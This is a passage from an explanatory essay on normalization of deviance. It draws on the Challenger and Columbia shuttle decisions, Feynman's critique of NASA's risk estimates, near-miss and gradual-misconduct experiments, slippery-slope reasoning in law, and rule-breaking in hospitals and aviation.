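| 1 in 25 | Mature rockets at 1 in 50, doubled for two boosters | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | For comparison | 8% |

The clean record barely helps in choosing between management's estimate and the engineers'. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first flight should, after 24 clean flights, favor management's by only about 56 to 44.

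NASA officials objected that Ullian had counted uncrewed rockets. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that NASA relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities because past crewed programs had been so successful. Feynman thought this was inconsistent, since NASA was appealing to history while refusing to calculate a failure rate from it.

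The engineers' judgment did not support management's number either. For the main engines, management again claimed a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, while Marshall's engineers estimated 1 in 300 and the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman made his own estimate of the risk from the engines' past failures. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

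NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before it retired the fleet in 2011. That rate is far closer to the engineers' estimate, although the design changed after each accident.

### Conditions outside the record

NASA changed the putty in 1983 and raised the leak-test pressure in 1984, so the earlier flights among the 24 had not tested the joint as crews assembled it for Challenger. Changes can also make an old record overstate the risk, as with the engines, whose early failures led to repairs.

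The larger problem was temperature, because only four of the 24 flights had launched with O-rings at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below. Four flights without a disaster give an upper bound of about 53 percent on the chance of one, and the single flight at 53 degrees gives a bound of 95 percent. There was no bound for a joint at 31 degrees, because NASA had never flown one. Another hundred warm flights would have provided almost no evidence about the risk of launching on the morning of January 28, 1986.

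The assumption of independence can fail for a similar reason. If a ring seals reliably above some temperature and fails below it, ten flights on warm days amount to one test that NASA repeated ten times, because the warmth that made the ring seal on the first flight also made it seal on the others.

To learn how cold affected the joint, engineers needed either a cold test or a good physical theory of how the joint behaved. In *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes an early opportunity for a cold test. In May 1980, a committee reviewing the shuttle before its first flight recommended full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with the propellant at 40 to 90 degrees. NASA replied that the tests it had already done or scheduled were enough. The recommended firings might not have covered a joint at 31 degrees,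 but they would have extended the evidence toward that temperature.

The case for flying with foam loss had a related flaw. The tank project cited 112 missions without dangerous damage, but a flight on which the bipod ramp stayed intact could not show whether an orbiter would survive being hit by a large piece of it. Only the flights that lost such a piece tested that. Six harmless losses would give an upper bound of about 39 percent, whereas 112 harmless losses would give less than 3 percent. (An AI developer who cites past deployments as evidence that a more capable model is safe has to answer the same question about which cases count.)

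### Feynman's objection to the safety factor

NASA officials also argued from the depth of the damage. In judging whether Challenger could fly, they noted that erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after someone cut it to a depth of one full radius. The officials called this "a safety factor of three". (Lawrence Mulloy's lower figure came from a different comparison.)

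Feynman replied with the example of a bridge. An engineer might design it to carry three times the expected load, a safety factor of three that leaves a reserve for heavier traffic than planned or for hidden flaws in the steel. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge had no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow the beam to crack under that load.

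The O-rings were not designed to erode. Engineers could divide the depth of erosion that would make a ring fail by the depth they had observed, but this ratio did not predict how much a ring would erode on the next flight. To rely on a ratio of three, they had to know that the next flight could not cause three times as much erosion. Feynman saw no basis for that confidence, since erosion varied between flights and between joints for reasons that nobody fully understood.

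Thiokol's calculation did not close this gap. The engineers had fitted a curve to data from a similar material, and the data points lay up to a factor of two above and below it, so erosion of twice the predicted depth would have been unsurprising even if the rest of the model was right. The strength of the gas jet depended on holes in the putty, which nobody could predict. Erosion depth was also an incomplete measure of danger, because hot gas could blow past a ring that had lost little or no rubber.

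Feynman accepted that engineers may sometimes tolerate damage that the original design ruled out. He noted that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, was considering whether to allow for the time a crack in a turbine blade takes to grow before the blade breaks. The FAA would do so only after careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. Feynman said that the shuttle's main engine met none of these conditions.

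The blades also show how an organization can keep a clean record by changing what counts as a failure. NASA seems to have begun with an FAA rule under which two samples each had to run without failure for twice the certified time. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. In the shuttle's high-pressure fuel pump, the earliest blade cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA then made that the limit. As Feynman read the old rule, the limit would have been half the life of the shortest-lived sample, or about 690 seconds.

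The reply to this objection was that one pump had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that is 1,900 seconds, so a limit of 1,375 looked cautious. But two other pumps had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond 1,375 seconds had cracks, and later experiments produced cracks as early as 1,150 seconds.

NASA's remaining defense was to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracks were a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this might be right, since three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades and none had broken. But three runs without a break are too few to rule out even a 60 percent failure rate at the usual confidence level.

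### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can test whether lucky escapes reassure people too much, because researchers can give all participants the same facts about a hazard and vary only what they hear about earlier outcomes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University and their colleagues have done most of this work. They define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending badly but, by luck, did not.

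Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's. Only luck had prevented a failure in the near miss, so it should have counted against the manager if participants had been judging the decisions.

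A second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, all participants saw data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Other materials Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper describe a simulation in which students chose a mission's daily operations, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and earned payoffs. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often and felt the risk was lower.

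The participants had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were updating that probability, as a statistician would, and concluded that this did not explain the results. They speculate that the feeling of danger comes from quick mental associations, while people work out a probability by following rules. If so, people may sometimes cite clean flights to justify a sense of safety they already have, and correcting their arithmetic would change less than one might hope.

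The team later found the effect in other settings. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that information about past near misses can lower people's sense of risk too far. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports the same effect in both professional risk experts and the general public, in scenarios about floods and hurricanes, so expertise does not seem to protect people much.

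*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) examined whether temperament could explain how people respond to near misses. Participants were told about a hurricane threat and given different information about an earlier near miss. Those who heard of a near miss without bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard nothing about one, or who heard of one with obvious bad consequences. General willingness to take risks did not differ between the groups, but people who heard about a harmless near miss became more optimistic, which explained at least part of the effect.

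Researchers outside the team have offered other explanations and found some contrary results. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of one case. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013) found that a near miss made people choose safer responses to a computer security problem when the choices were described as gains.

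One field study points the other way. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina had evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened a few weeks later, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave.

AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article from an association of workplace health specialists, overstates the case when it calls the research on near misses unequivocal. Several experiments, with several kinds of participants, have found that near misses reassure people. But one small team ran most of the experiments, and in most of them participants made choices about imagined hazards. People with a real hurricane offshore have more information than a paragraph about a previous escape.

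### The same event as resilience or vulnerability

Whether a near miss reassures people depends heavily on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people underestimated later dangers and took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The effect weakened, and people took more precautions, when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

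Dillon calls these readings resilient, meaning that the system withstood the threat, and vulnerable, meaning that it escaped through luck. In January 1985, hot gas passed the primary ring in two of the shuttle's field joints but did not get past the secondary ring. An engineer could say that the backup had worked, or that the main seal had failed twice on one flight.

Both statements are true, and a simple calculation shows how to combine them. Suppose a joint fails only if its primary ring fails and its secondary ring then fails too, and that every value from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely for each probability. After 24 flights without any trouble, the estimated chance of losing the joint is about 1.9 percent per flight. If the primary ring had instead failed on three of the 24 flights and the secondary had held each time, the estimate for the secondary would be better, but the estimate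 for the primary would be worse by a larger factor. The combined risk would be about 3.1 percent, even though no joint was lost in either case.

The real secondary ring deserved less credit than the imaginary one because NASA had officially stopped relying on it in 1982. In general, a harmless exception is better read as a sign of resilience when a known safeguard prevented the harm and will be there next time. If something accidental prevented it, such as the aluminum plate that happened to lie under the missing tile on Atlantis in 1988, the exception is better read as a sign of vulnerability.

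Counting only successes and failures leaves out near misses. A NASA paper, *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, warns that a program with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that had a single unusual failure.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that predicted how individuals would respond to a near-miss scenario. Leaders seem to have some influence too. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, reports on research coauthored by Peter Madsen, which found that NASA recognized more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's significance. This is a correlation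 within one agency, so other changes at NASA may explain part of it.

### When it is reasonable to trim a margin

An organization that never relaxed a precaution would waste a lot of money and time. The organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken included this point in their 1988 explanation of the Challenger disaster. When something keeps working, people infer that its margins may be larger than necessary, so they cut an inspection, a spare part or some time from the schedule. If it still works, they cut again. Starbuck and Milliken called this fine-tuning and regarded it as a way of learning from experience. In their account, engineers and managers fine-tune while pursuing partly conflicting goals, and they keep cutting until there is a serious failure.

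This can be a good way to run a warehouse. A manager who keeps 30 days of stock might reduce it to 25, then to 20, and stop when the shelves occasionally run empty. Each shortage costs a few sales and shows where the limit is, so the manager can restore some of the stock.

The method works badly when the first clear failure is a catastrophe. Trimming can still be reasonable then, but someone has to measure the remaining margin directly instead of inferring it from the fact that nothing has failed yet. According to Feynman, engine makers usually do this by studying the materials and testing individual parts until they understand their limits. They build the whole engine only after that, so most of the failures happen cheaply on a test stand.

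Each cut also needs its own evidence. Suppose a program loosens a limit after every four clean flights. By the 24th flight its record looks impressive, but the first 20 flights took place under stricter limits. Only four took place under the latest one, and four clean flights cannot rule out a loss rate of 50 percent.

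## How one exception becomes the reason for the next

Organizations often justify the latest cut in a margin by pointing to the cut before it. They argue that reviewers who allowed the last exception need a reason to refuse this one. This is a claim about consistency, unlike the argument that a departure is probably safe because it has done no harm, which is a claim about risk.

People usually make both arguments together, but they can be made separately. Suppose a plant limits its pumps to a pressure of 100, and on Monday the safety manager lets one crew run at 110. On Tuesday a second crew asks for the same thing before the first crew has switched its pump on, so nobody has learned whether 110 is safe. The manager will still find the second request harder to refuse, because refusing it would mean either explaining how the second crew differs from the first or admitting that Monday's decision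 was a mistake.

Lawrence Mulloy's complaint on the night before the Challenger launch was partly of this kind. He objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule, but whether the rule was new had no bearing on whether cold rubber would seal.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that accepting the first deviation changed how NASA's engineers classified all later ones. They stopped treating O-ring erosion and foam strikes as violations of the design, and the Board compared the range of experience they accepted to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger deviations.

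According to Vaughan, NASA's flight reviews reinforced the pattern, because once reviewers concluded that an anomaly was safe to fly, they relied on that conclusion in later reviews instead of reexamining it.

NASA did stop flying for other faults, sometimes for months, including wiring problems and a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It had no habit of accepting those faults, and they had an obvious connection to losing a shuttle, which O-ring erosion and foam did not seem to have. Either difference could explain why NASA was stricter about them, so the comparison can't show how much of its tolerance for erosion and foam came from precedent.

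### From 100 to 214 in eight steps

Go back to the plant with a limit of 100, and suppose its reviewers accept anything up to 10 percent above the worst case they have already accepted. This is a moving baseline. If every request asks for as much as the reviewers will allow, the accepted value grows like this:

| Exception | Value accepted | Above the last accepted value | Above the original limit |
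|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 7 | 195 | 10% | 95% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |

The reviewers in this example approve only small increases. Those who accept 214 compare it with 195 and see an increase of only 10 percent. They would have refused immediately if someone had asked for 214 at the start.

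A reviewer with a fixed baseline compares every request with 100. With the same 10 percent tolerance, she accepts 110 and refuses 121. She therefore first disagrees with her colleagues at the second request, when the dispute is over 11 units and she probably looks fussy.

A smaller tolerance only delays the result. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the accepted value after n exceptions is 100 × 1.1^n, so it passes twice the original limit after eight exceptions. With 5 percent it takes 15, and with 1 percent it takes 70. The value levels off only if the permitted increases shrink fast enough. If the reviewers allowed an increase of 10 units the first time and half as much each time after that, the value would never reach 120, but that rule has a fixed ceiling built into it.

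The baseline also can only rise. If the next pump after the eighth exception runs at 105, the worst accepted case is still 214.

The example assumes that requests keep getting bigger, which is the assumption most likely to fail. A machine that behaves the same way every day produces results within some range, and the baseline would stop moving once it reached the worst of them. The deepest erosion on a primary O-ring in a recovered field joint came on the second shuttle flight, so no later flight required accepting deeper erosion on that measure.

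Requests can grow because conditions change, as they did when NASA raised the leak-test pressure and launched in colder weather. They can also grow because people learn what reviewers will allow. Once reviewers accept 110, a planner can write a production schedule that needs 110 every day. If an unexpectedly busy week then needs 121, the reviewers' own decision has helped produce the next request.

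Deviations can also change in kind rather than degree, which makes drift harder to track. NASA engineers accepted hot gas eroding a primary O-ring in the space shuttle's boosters, then accepted gas getting past a primary O-ring and heating the secondary one. Each kind of damage resembled one they already knew, but nobody could measure how much worse the new one was.

### Slippery slopes in law

Legal scholars have studied this pattern closely, because judges are supposed to treat like cases alike. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. The later decision doesn't have to follow logically from the earlier one.

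Frederick Schauer, who published a well-known article on the subject in 1985, was more skeptical. In a passage quoted on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, he warns that many slippery-slope claims are exaggerated and that anyone who makes one must provide empirical support. This demand is fair because almost any exception resembles something worse, and most exceptions never lead to it.

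In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman describe "sorites with precedent", a process very close to the moving baseline. The sorites is an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain always seems to leave a heap, so by repeating the step one can argue that a single grain is a heap.

To see how this works with precedent, suppose every possible case has a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is the clearest case against taking some action and 1 is the clearest case for it. Judges treat two cases as similar if their numbers differ by less than 0.1. They take the action in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.90 because it is similar, then in one at 0.85, and so on. By the 18th case they are taking the action at 0.10, close to the clearest case against it.

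The mistake is to assume that similarity carries over from one pair of cases to the next. The case at 0.90 is similar to the one at 0.95, and the one at 0.85 is similar to the one at 0.90, but the cases at 0.95 and 0.85 are not similar by the judges' own test. Judges can see this by looking at the whole series, but not by comparing the current case only with the nearest precedent.

Rizzo and Whitman also point out that the same process can run the other way. If the earliest decisions had been refusals, judges could have reasoned step by step toward refusing to act in cases that clearly called for action. So precedent alone doesn't explain why organizations drift toward looser limits instead of stricter ones. Production pressure probably explains much of the drift, since a crew that needs to run its pump at 121 will ask for permission, while hardly anyone asks for a lower limit on their own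 work.

People compare a case with the last one instead of with the original standard partly because it saves effort. Volokh argues that people have little time for small changes, so they often ignore them or defer to institutions whose judgment they generally trust. Judges who see four similar decisions in a row may quickly infer a general rule from them, and save their skepticism for a decision that differs sharply from the others. Objecting to a small change can also make the objector look petty or extreme. A rule can therefore move from A to B to C to D, although nobody would have agreed to go from A to D directly.

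Concern for reputation can also lead from one exception to the next. Rizzo and Whitman imagine judges who sometimes sympathize with the losing side but want colleagues to see them following precedent. At first, only the most sympathetic judge will make an exception. Once a few exceptions exist, a more cautious judge can cite them and make another with less risk to her reputation. The number of exceptions grows even if no judge's sympathies or principles have changed. The same could happen on a safety board, where a member who would have refused to sign the first waiver may be willing to sign a later one because others have already been approved.

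Some conditions make such slides much more likely. Volokh thinks they would be unlikely among fully rational people with unlimited time and simple preferences, because a proposal that was unpopular today would still be unpopular tomorrow. Rizzo and Whitman argue that the risk rises when decision makers disagree about the reason for a rule, when the reason is vague, or when the reason is clear but people lack the facts to apply it.

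That last condition held for NASA's O-rings. Everyone agreed that the joint had to seal, but nobody could measure how close it had come to failing, so in practice NASA relied on past cases.

### Whether a good distinction can stop the slide

The usual reply is that people can refuse the later request. Volokh quotes critics who say that people who accept a slippery-slope argument reject a sound decision today "for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow". On this view, if 110 is fine and 121 is dangerous, the reviewers should accept 110 and refuse 121.

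This reply is often correct, but whether it is depends largely on the reason the reviewers give for the first exception. Volokh explains in *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, that one decision sets a precedent for another when the justification for the first would also justify the second. Suppose the manager lets a crew run at 110 because its pump has a thicker casing. That reason doesn't apply to a crew with an ordinary pump, and it doesn't obviously justify 121. If she instead writes that 10 percent is a minor increase, that reason also applies to every later request in the table.

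But Volokh thinks the right question is whether the people who decide later will draw the line in the same place, not whether someone can draw one. His example is a nine-member US Supreme Court considering whether the government may ban insulting epithets. The Court can protect all epithets, allow bans only on bigoted ones, or allow bans on all of them.

Suppose three justices most want to protect all epithets, but think allowing bans on only the bigoted ones is the worst option. Two want to allow bans on bigoted epithets only, and otherwise prefer full protection. The other four want to allow as many bans as possible. A direct move from full protection to allowing bans on all epithets would fail five to four. But a move to allow bans on only bigoted epithets would pass six to three, and a further move to allow bans on all epithets would then pass seven to two.

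The two justices who wanted a limited exception have ended up with the result they like least, although nobody changed their mind or made a logical error. Five justices would still prefer full protection to the final result, but if even one of them feels bound by the new precedent, the Court won't have a majority to restore it.

A safety board could get stuck in the same way. Some members may oppose all exceptions but also feel strongly that a rule should apply equally to every site. Once one site has an exception, they may vote to extend it to the others.

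A clear numerical line doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can apply the same reasoning to the line itself. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a rule that forbids executing murderers whose IQ is below a set score. Courts could apply the rule without comparing cases. But if the state may execute a person with an IQ of 70, someone will ask why a person with an IQ of 69 should be treated differently, and a legislature could move the cutoff one point at a time.

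Asking what a rule is for can help. Rizzo and Whitman borrow an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule against vehicles in a park. Someone could extend "vehicle" to toy cars and wheelchairs through a series of analogies, but these clearly don't count if the rule's purpose is to protect pedestrians from serious traffic accidents. This question works because most people agree on the purpose and can tell whether a given object threatens it.

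The O-rings were meant to form a seal, so whether a ring had sealed was a more useful question than how much rubber it had lost. Roger Boisjoly drew this distinction in 1985, but it didn't persuade the decision-makers.

In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette separates logical slippery slopes from causal ones. He notes that drawing a line between cases may answer only the logical kind, because people may still slide for psychological, social or political reasons. For an organization, then, having a good distinction matters less than recording it when granting the exception and requiring later reviewers to read it. An expiry date on the exception would also help, because the next request would then start from the original limit.

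Precedent can also lead an organization away from a bad standard. Volokh describes how the Supreme Court first gave strong protection to political advocacy, then extended protection to entertainment in 1948 and later to most sexually themed speech. Some of the justices who took the first step might have been dismayed by the last, but many people now regard the whole development as progress.

### Experiments on gradual misconduct

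Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people tolerate misconduct more easily when it grows slowly. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment that most closely resembles the moving baseline. Its 76 participants, mostly students, saw 16 pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the jar's contents.

Participants could reject an estimate and earn nothing, or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the truth and earn 4 percent of the estimated amount. The computer checked estimates at random 10 percent of the time, and participants lost $5 if a check showed they had approved an estimate outside that range.

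Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in round 11. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52 percent of them and the abrupt group 24 percent, a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Both groups had little motive to cheat, since approving a $14 estimate earned them only about six cents on average after the expected penalty.

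A follow-up study with 74 people tested whether the gradual group had come to believe the inflated numbers. After 12 rounds, participants estimated the contents of the jar themselves and earned money for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. The slow increase seemed to have shifted what people believed, but their guesses were still far below the estimates they had just been approving.

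Bazerman no longer stands by these findings. He explained why in a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

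One failed replication doesn't prove that gradual change makes no difference. But since a co-author has disowned the paper and has no data to reproduce its results, I don't think its numbers should count as evidence.

Other experiments examine people's own dishonesty rather than their tolerance of someone else's. David Welsh and colleagues reported in 2015, from four studies with several rounds each, that small transgressions lead people toward larger ones. They attributed this partly to moral disengagement, the ways people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply.

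Big Think quotes researchers who describe an experiment in which the reward for cheating rose over several rounds. Fifty percent of participants cheated in the first round for 25 cents a problem, and 60 percent cheated in the last for $2.50 a problem. Among people who had no opportunity to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30 percent cheated in the last.

The gap between 60 and 30 percent may exist because people in the gradual group used their earlier cheating to excuse more of it. They had also had two rounds to discover that cheating was easy and that nobody stopped them. If that explains the gap, the result is closer to the experiments on near misses, in which people felt safer after a lucky escape, than to an effect of precedent.

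In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues had participants advise a partner about how much money a jar contained. Participants sometimes stood to gain by misleading the partner, and in those cases their lies grew with repetition. Brain scans showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to lying over time. A larger drop in this response from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in the lie after that. This fits the idea that people stop feeling uncomfortable about lying, but the correlation can't establish that the weaker response caused the bigger lies.

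Given what happened to the penny-jar experiment, neither result deserves much weight unless other laboratories can repeat it. Another reason for caution is that gradual moral decline makes a very believable story. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro found in *On the Highway to Hell* that observers expect someone who has committed an immoral act to behave worse in the future than in the past. Their studies measured these perceptions, not whether wrongdoers actually got worse. People who expect a slide may easily see one in an ambiguous history.

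These experiments are weak, but that does limited damage to the case for precedent because they mostly studied people who fail to notice a change or stop feeling bad about it. NASA's engineers noticed the O-ring damage, measured it and signed off on it, and the reviewers in the pump example could also know that the original limit was 100. The support for precedent as a cause of drift therefore comes mainly from case histories and from reasoning about how groups decide. Nobody has separated the effect of precedent at NASA from the effect of the clean record.

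### People who never saw the exception

Participants in the cheating experiments remembered what they had already done. People who have cheated once have a motive to decide that cheating is trivial, because otherwise they have to think less of themselves. Rizzo and Whitman would call this a microprocess, one that Robinson Crusoe could go through alone on his island. In their own example, Crusoe learns to value rest and ends up lazy.

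Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described how a group passes on an exception in a 2003 article on corruption in organizations. In their account, a first corrupt act becomes part of the organization's structures and routines, members develop justifications for it, and they teach newcomers to regard it as permissible or even desirable. These three processes reinforce one another, so the practice can survive after the people who started it have left. Gino and Bazerman quote Ashforth and Anand's remark that people "may be unable to see the inappropriateness of their behaviors" once such acts become routine.

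An engineer who joins the plant after the eighth exception learns from her colleagues to run the pumps at 214, and the production schedule depends on it. She may never see the number 100, which appears only in an old manual that nobody uses. She has never lowered a standard and has no past misconduct to excuse. To her, 214 is the standard, and a colleague who asks for 235 is asking for a 10 percent exception.

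Newcomers also have a sensible reason to trust existing practices. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh argues that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound. That is usually a reasonable guess, since a new engineer can't recheck every limit in the plant. It goes wrong when everyone makes it, because each person then mistakes the previous person's acceptance for independent confirmation.

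People who break a rule may also face milder punishment if they are imitating someone high-ranking. Christopher Bauman, Leigh Tost and Madeline Ong drew this conclusion from five studies, which Newswise reports on in *UCI-led research shows employees can get away with unethical behavior*. Punishing a junior employee for doing what the boss does seems unfair, so an exception from the top can weaken enforcement for everyone below.

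Ashforth and Anand wrote about corruption, where at least the first people involved usually know they are doing something wrong. Their account of newcomers seems to apply equally well to an exception that someone granted openly and in good faith. An approved exception may even be easier to pass on, because newcomers can check that someone signed off on it.

Replacing people may not end a practice that rests on precedent. A new manager may well correct a predecessor's faulty reasoning, but he also inherits the file, the schedule and a staff who learned the job under the looser limit. After Challenger, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible for the flawed decisions, and others took early retirement, but the agency went on accepting foam losses, as it had since 1983. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later warned that retirements, resignations and transfers would not be enough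 to solve NASA's problems.

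## Whether the pattern holds beyond NASA

The case for normalization of deviance rests mainly on two accidents at one agency, which researchers studied because they ended in disaster. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, calls it "a seemingly universal truth" that people find early warning signals after major accidents. Ignored warnings may well cause accidents, but perhaps every complex organization has old complaints and waived rules, and investigators look for them only after something has gone badly wrong.

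Suppose 900 of 1,000 chemical plants tolerate some departure from their own rules, and 1 percent of plants explode whether or not they tolerate one. Investigators would study ten explosions and find a tolerated departure at about nine of the plants. Anyone who read only their reports would blame the departures, although these had made no difference. To correct the mistake, a reader would need records from the 990 plants that didn't explode, 891 of which also tolerated a departure, but hardly anyone writes reports about those plants.

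The managers who discussed Challenger the night before its launch made the same mistake when they compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage.

Hindsight is a separate problem because once people know which part failed, an old memo about it looks like an obvious warning, while similar memos about other parts go unread. Even Vaughan, who relied on documents written before the accident, knew which joint had failed and so which documents to look for. A fairer test would look just as closely at components that received waivers and never failed.

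*Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes checking medical records to see how often staff do what looks like a deviation. Otherwise, investigators may mistake something everybody on the ward does for one person's error.

### Thirty-three studies in other industries

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases for "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization" and found 147 papers. They removed papers on unrelated subjects or outside high-risk industries, 20 that they could not get in full, and four that dealt only with the space shuttle. Of the 33 papers left, 14 were about healthcare, and the others covered oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, rail and several other fields.

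Seven factors recurred in these papers:

- people getting used to risk
- production pressure
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- workplace culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- how well the organization responded to early signs of trouble

Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Getting used to risk came up in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries, but only three of the healthcare papers. Sedlar and colleagues treat getting used to risk as a precursor of normalized deviance, and suggest that medicine's habit of blaming individuals may keep it hidden. Another possible explanation is that hospital staff break rules mainly for other reasons, such as lack of time.

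Most of the papers contain little new evidence. The review lists 13 as conceptual articles, seven as case studies, six as analyses of incidents or malpractice claims, and two as reviews of other people's work. Researchers observed or questioned people at work for only five of the papers, two of which were written to explain accidents.

One of the remaining three, a 2015 study of train drivers by Anjum Naweed and colleagues, comes closer to meeting the objection. The drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so they could run their trains faster. On some journeys they routinely passed one caution signal after another without getting a clear one.

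The review can't show how common normalization of deviance is. Researchers who found workers following the rules would have had little reason to use the phrase, so the search would have missed their papers. The agreement among the 33 papers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the researchers took the idea from Vaughan and may have looked for the factors she described. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge that only one person coded the papers and that their model is untested. They did not grade the papers' quality, since the usual tools do not suit conceptual articles.

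### Why hospital staff break rules

*The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) gives examples from hospitals. Banja is a medical ethicist at Emory University, and he heard several of the examples from doctors and nurses.

In one neonatal unit, a nurse with some of a drug left over was supposed to call a colleague, who would watch her throw it away and then enter her own password as proof. The nurses were busy and resented the suggestion that they might steal drugs, so they shared their passwords and entered one another's without a witness.

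In another hospital, a surgeon touched the tip of his instrument to his face mask. Everyone froze for a few seconds, and then he carried on. Five minutes later he did it again, and nobody reacted. When a medical student asked about it afterward, a nurse said it was "no big deal" because they would give the patient antibiotics. The patient recovered.

In a third case, a patient died. An anesthesiologist had turned off the ventilator so that a surgeon could take an x-ray, and it stayed off. Someone had silenced the operating room's alarms indefinitely, possibly because the staff found the beeping annoying.

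Banja gives seven reasons for such behavior. Staff may think a rule is stupid or slow, or may never have learned it properly. New technology can disrupt their routines. Some believe they are breaking the rule for the patient's good, or that it is meant for less trustworthy people. Managers soften bad news as they pass it upward, and colleagues are afraid to object. Banja cites a 2005 study in which more than 1,700 health professionals described confronting colleagues as difficult to impossible.

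A run of harmless exceptions plays a fairly small part in these explanations. The nurses had reasons to share passwords from the first day of the rule, so the practice may not have developed gradually. Banja also describes a woman who tore the fingertip off her glove to feel babies' veins before drawing blood. Her supervisor confronted her three times before she stopped, so the unit had not accepted tearing the glove. The surgeon's case fits the pattern best, because the staff plainly recognized the first contamination as a problem, ignored the second and then reassured a newcomer.

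Stories like these don't show how common the pattern is. *Banja: Shortcuts and normalization of deviance* (2010), an article on clinician.com, mentions a study in which about 17 percent of anesthesiologists disconnected blood pressure or heart monitors before the patient woke up. Interviews in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* support the idea that newcomers adapt. One person recalled a clinician who arrived thinking the hospital's process for obtaining blood was looser than elsewhere, but later came to accept it.

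### Skipped checks before takeoff

Aviation has better data because aircraft record what their pilots do. On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet overran the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. Before takeoff they were supposed to move the controls through their full range, which would have revealed the lock, but they skipped this check.

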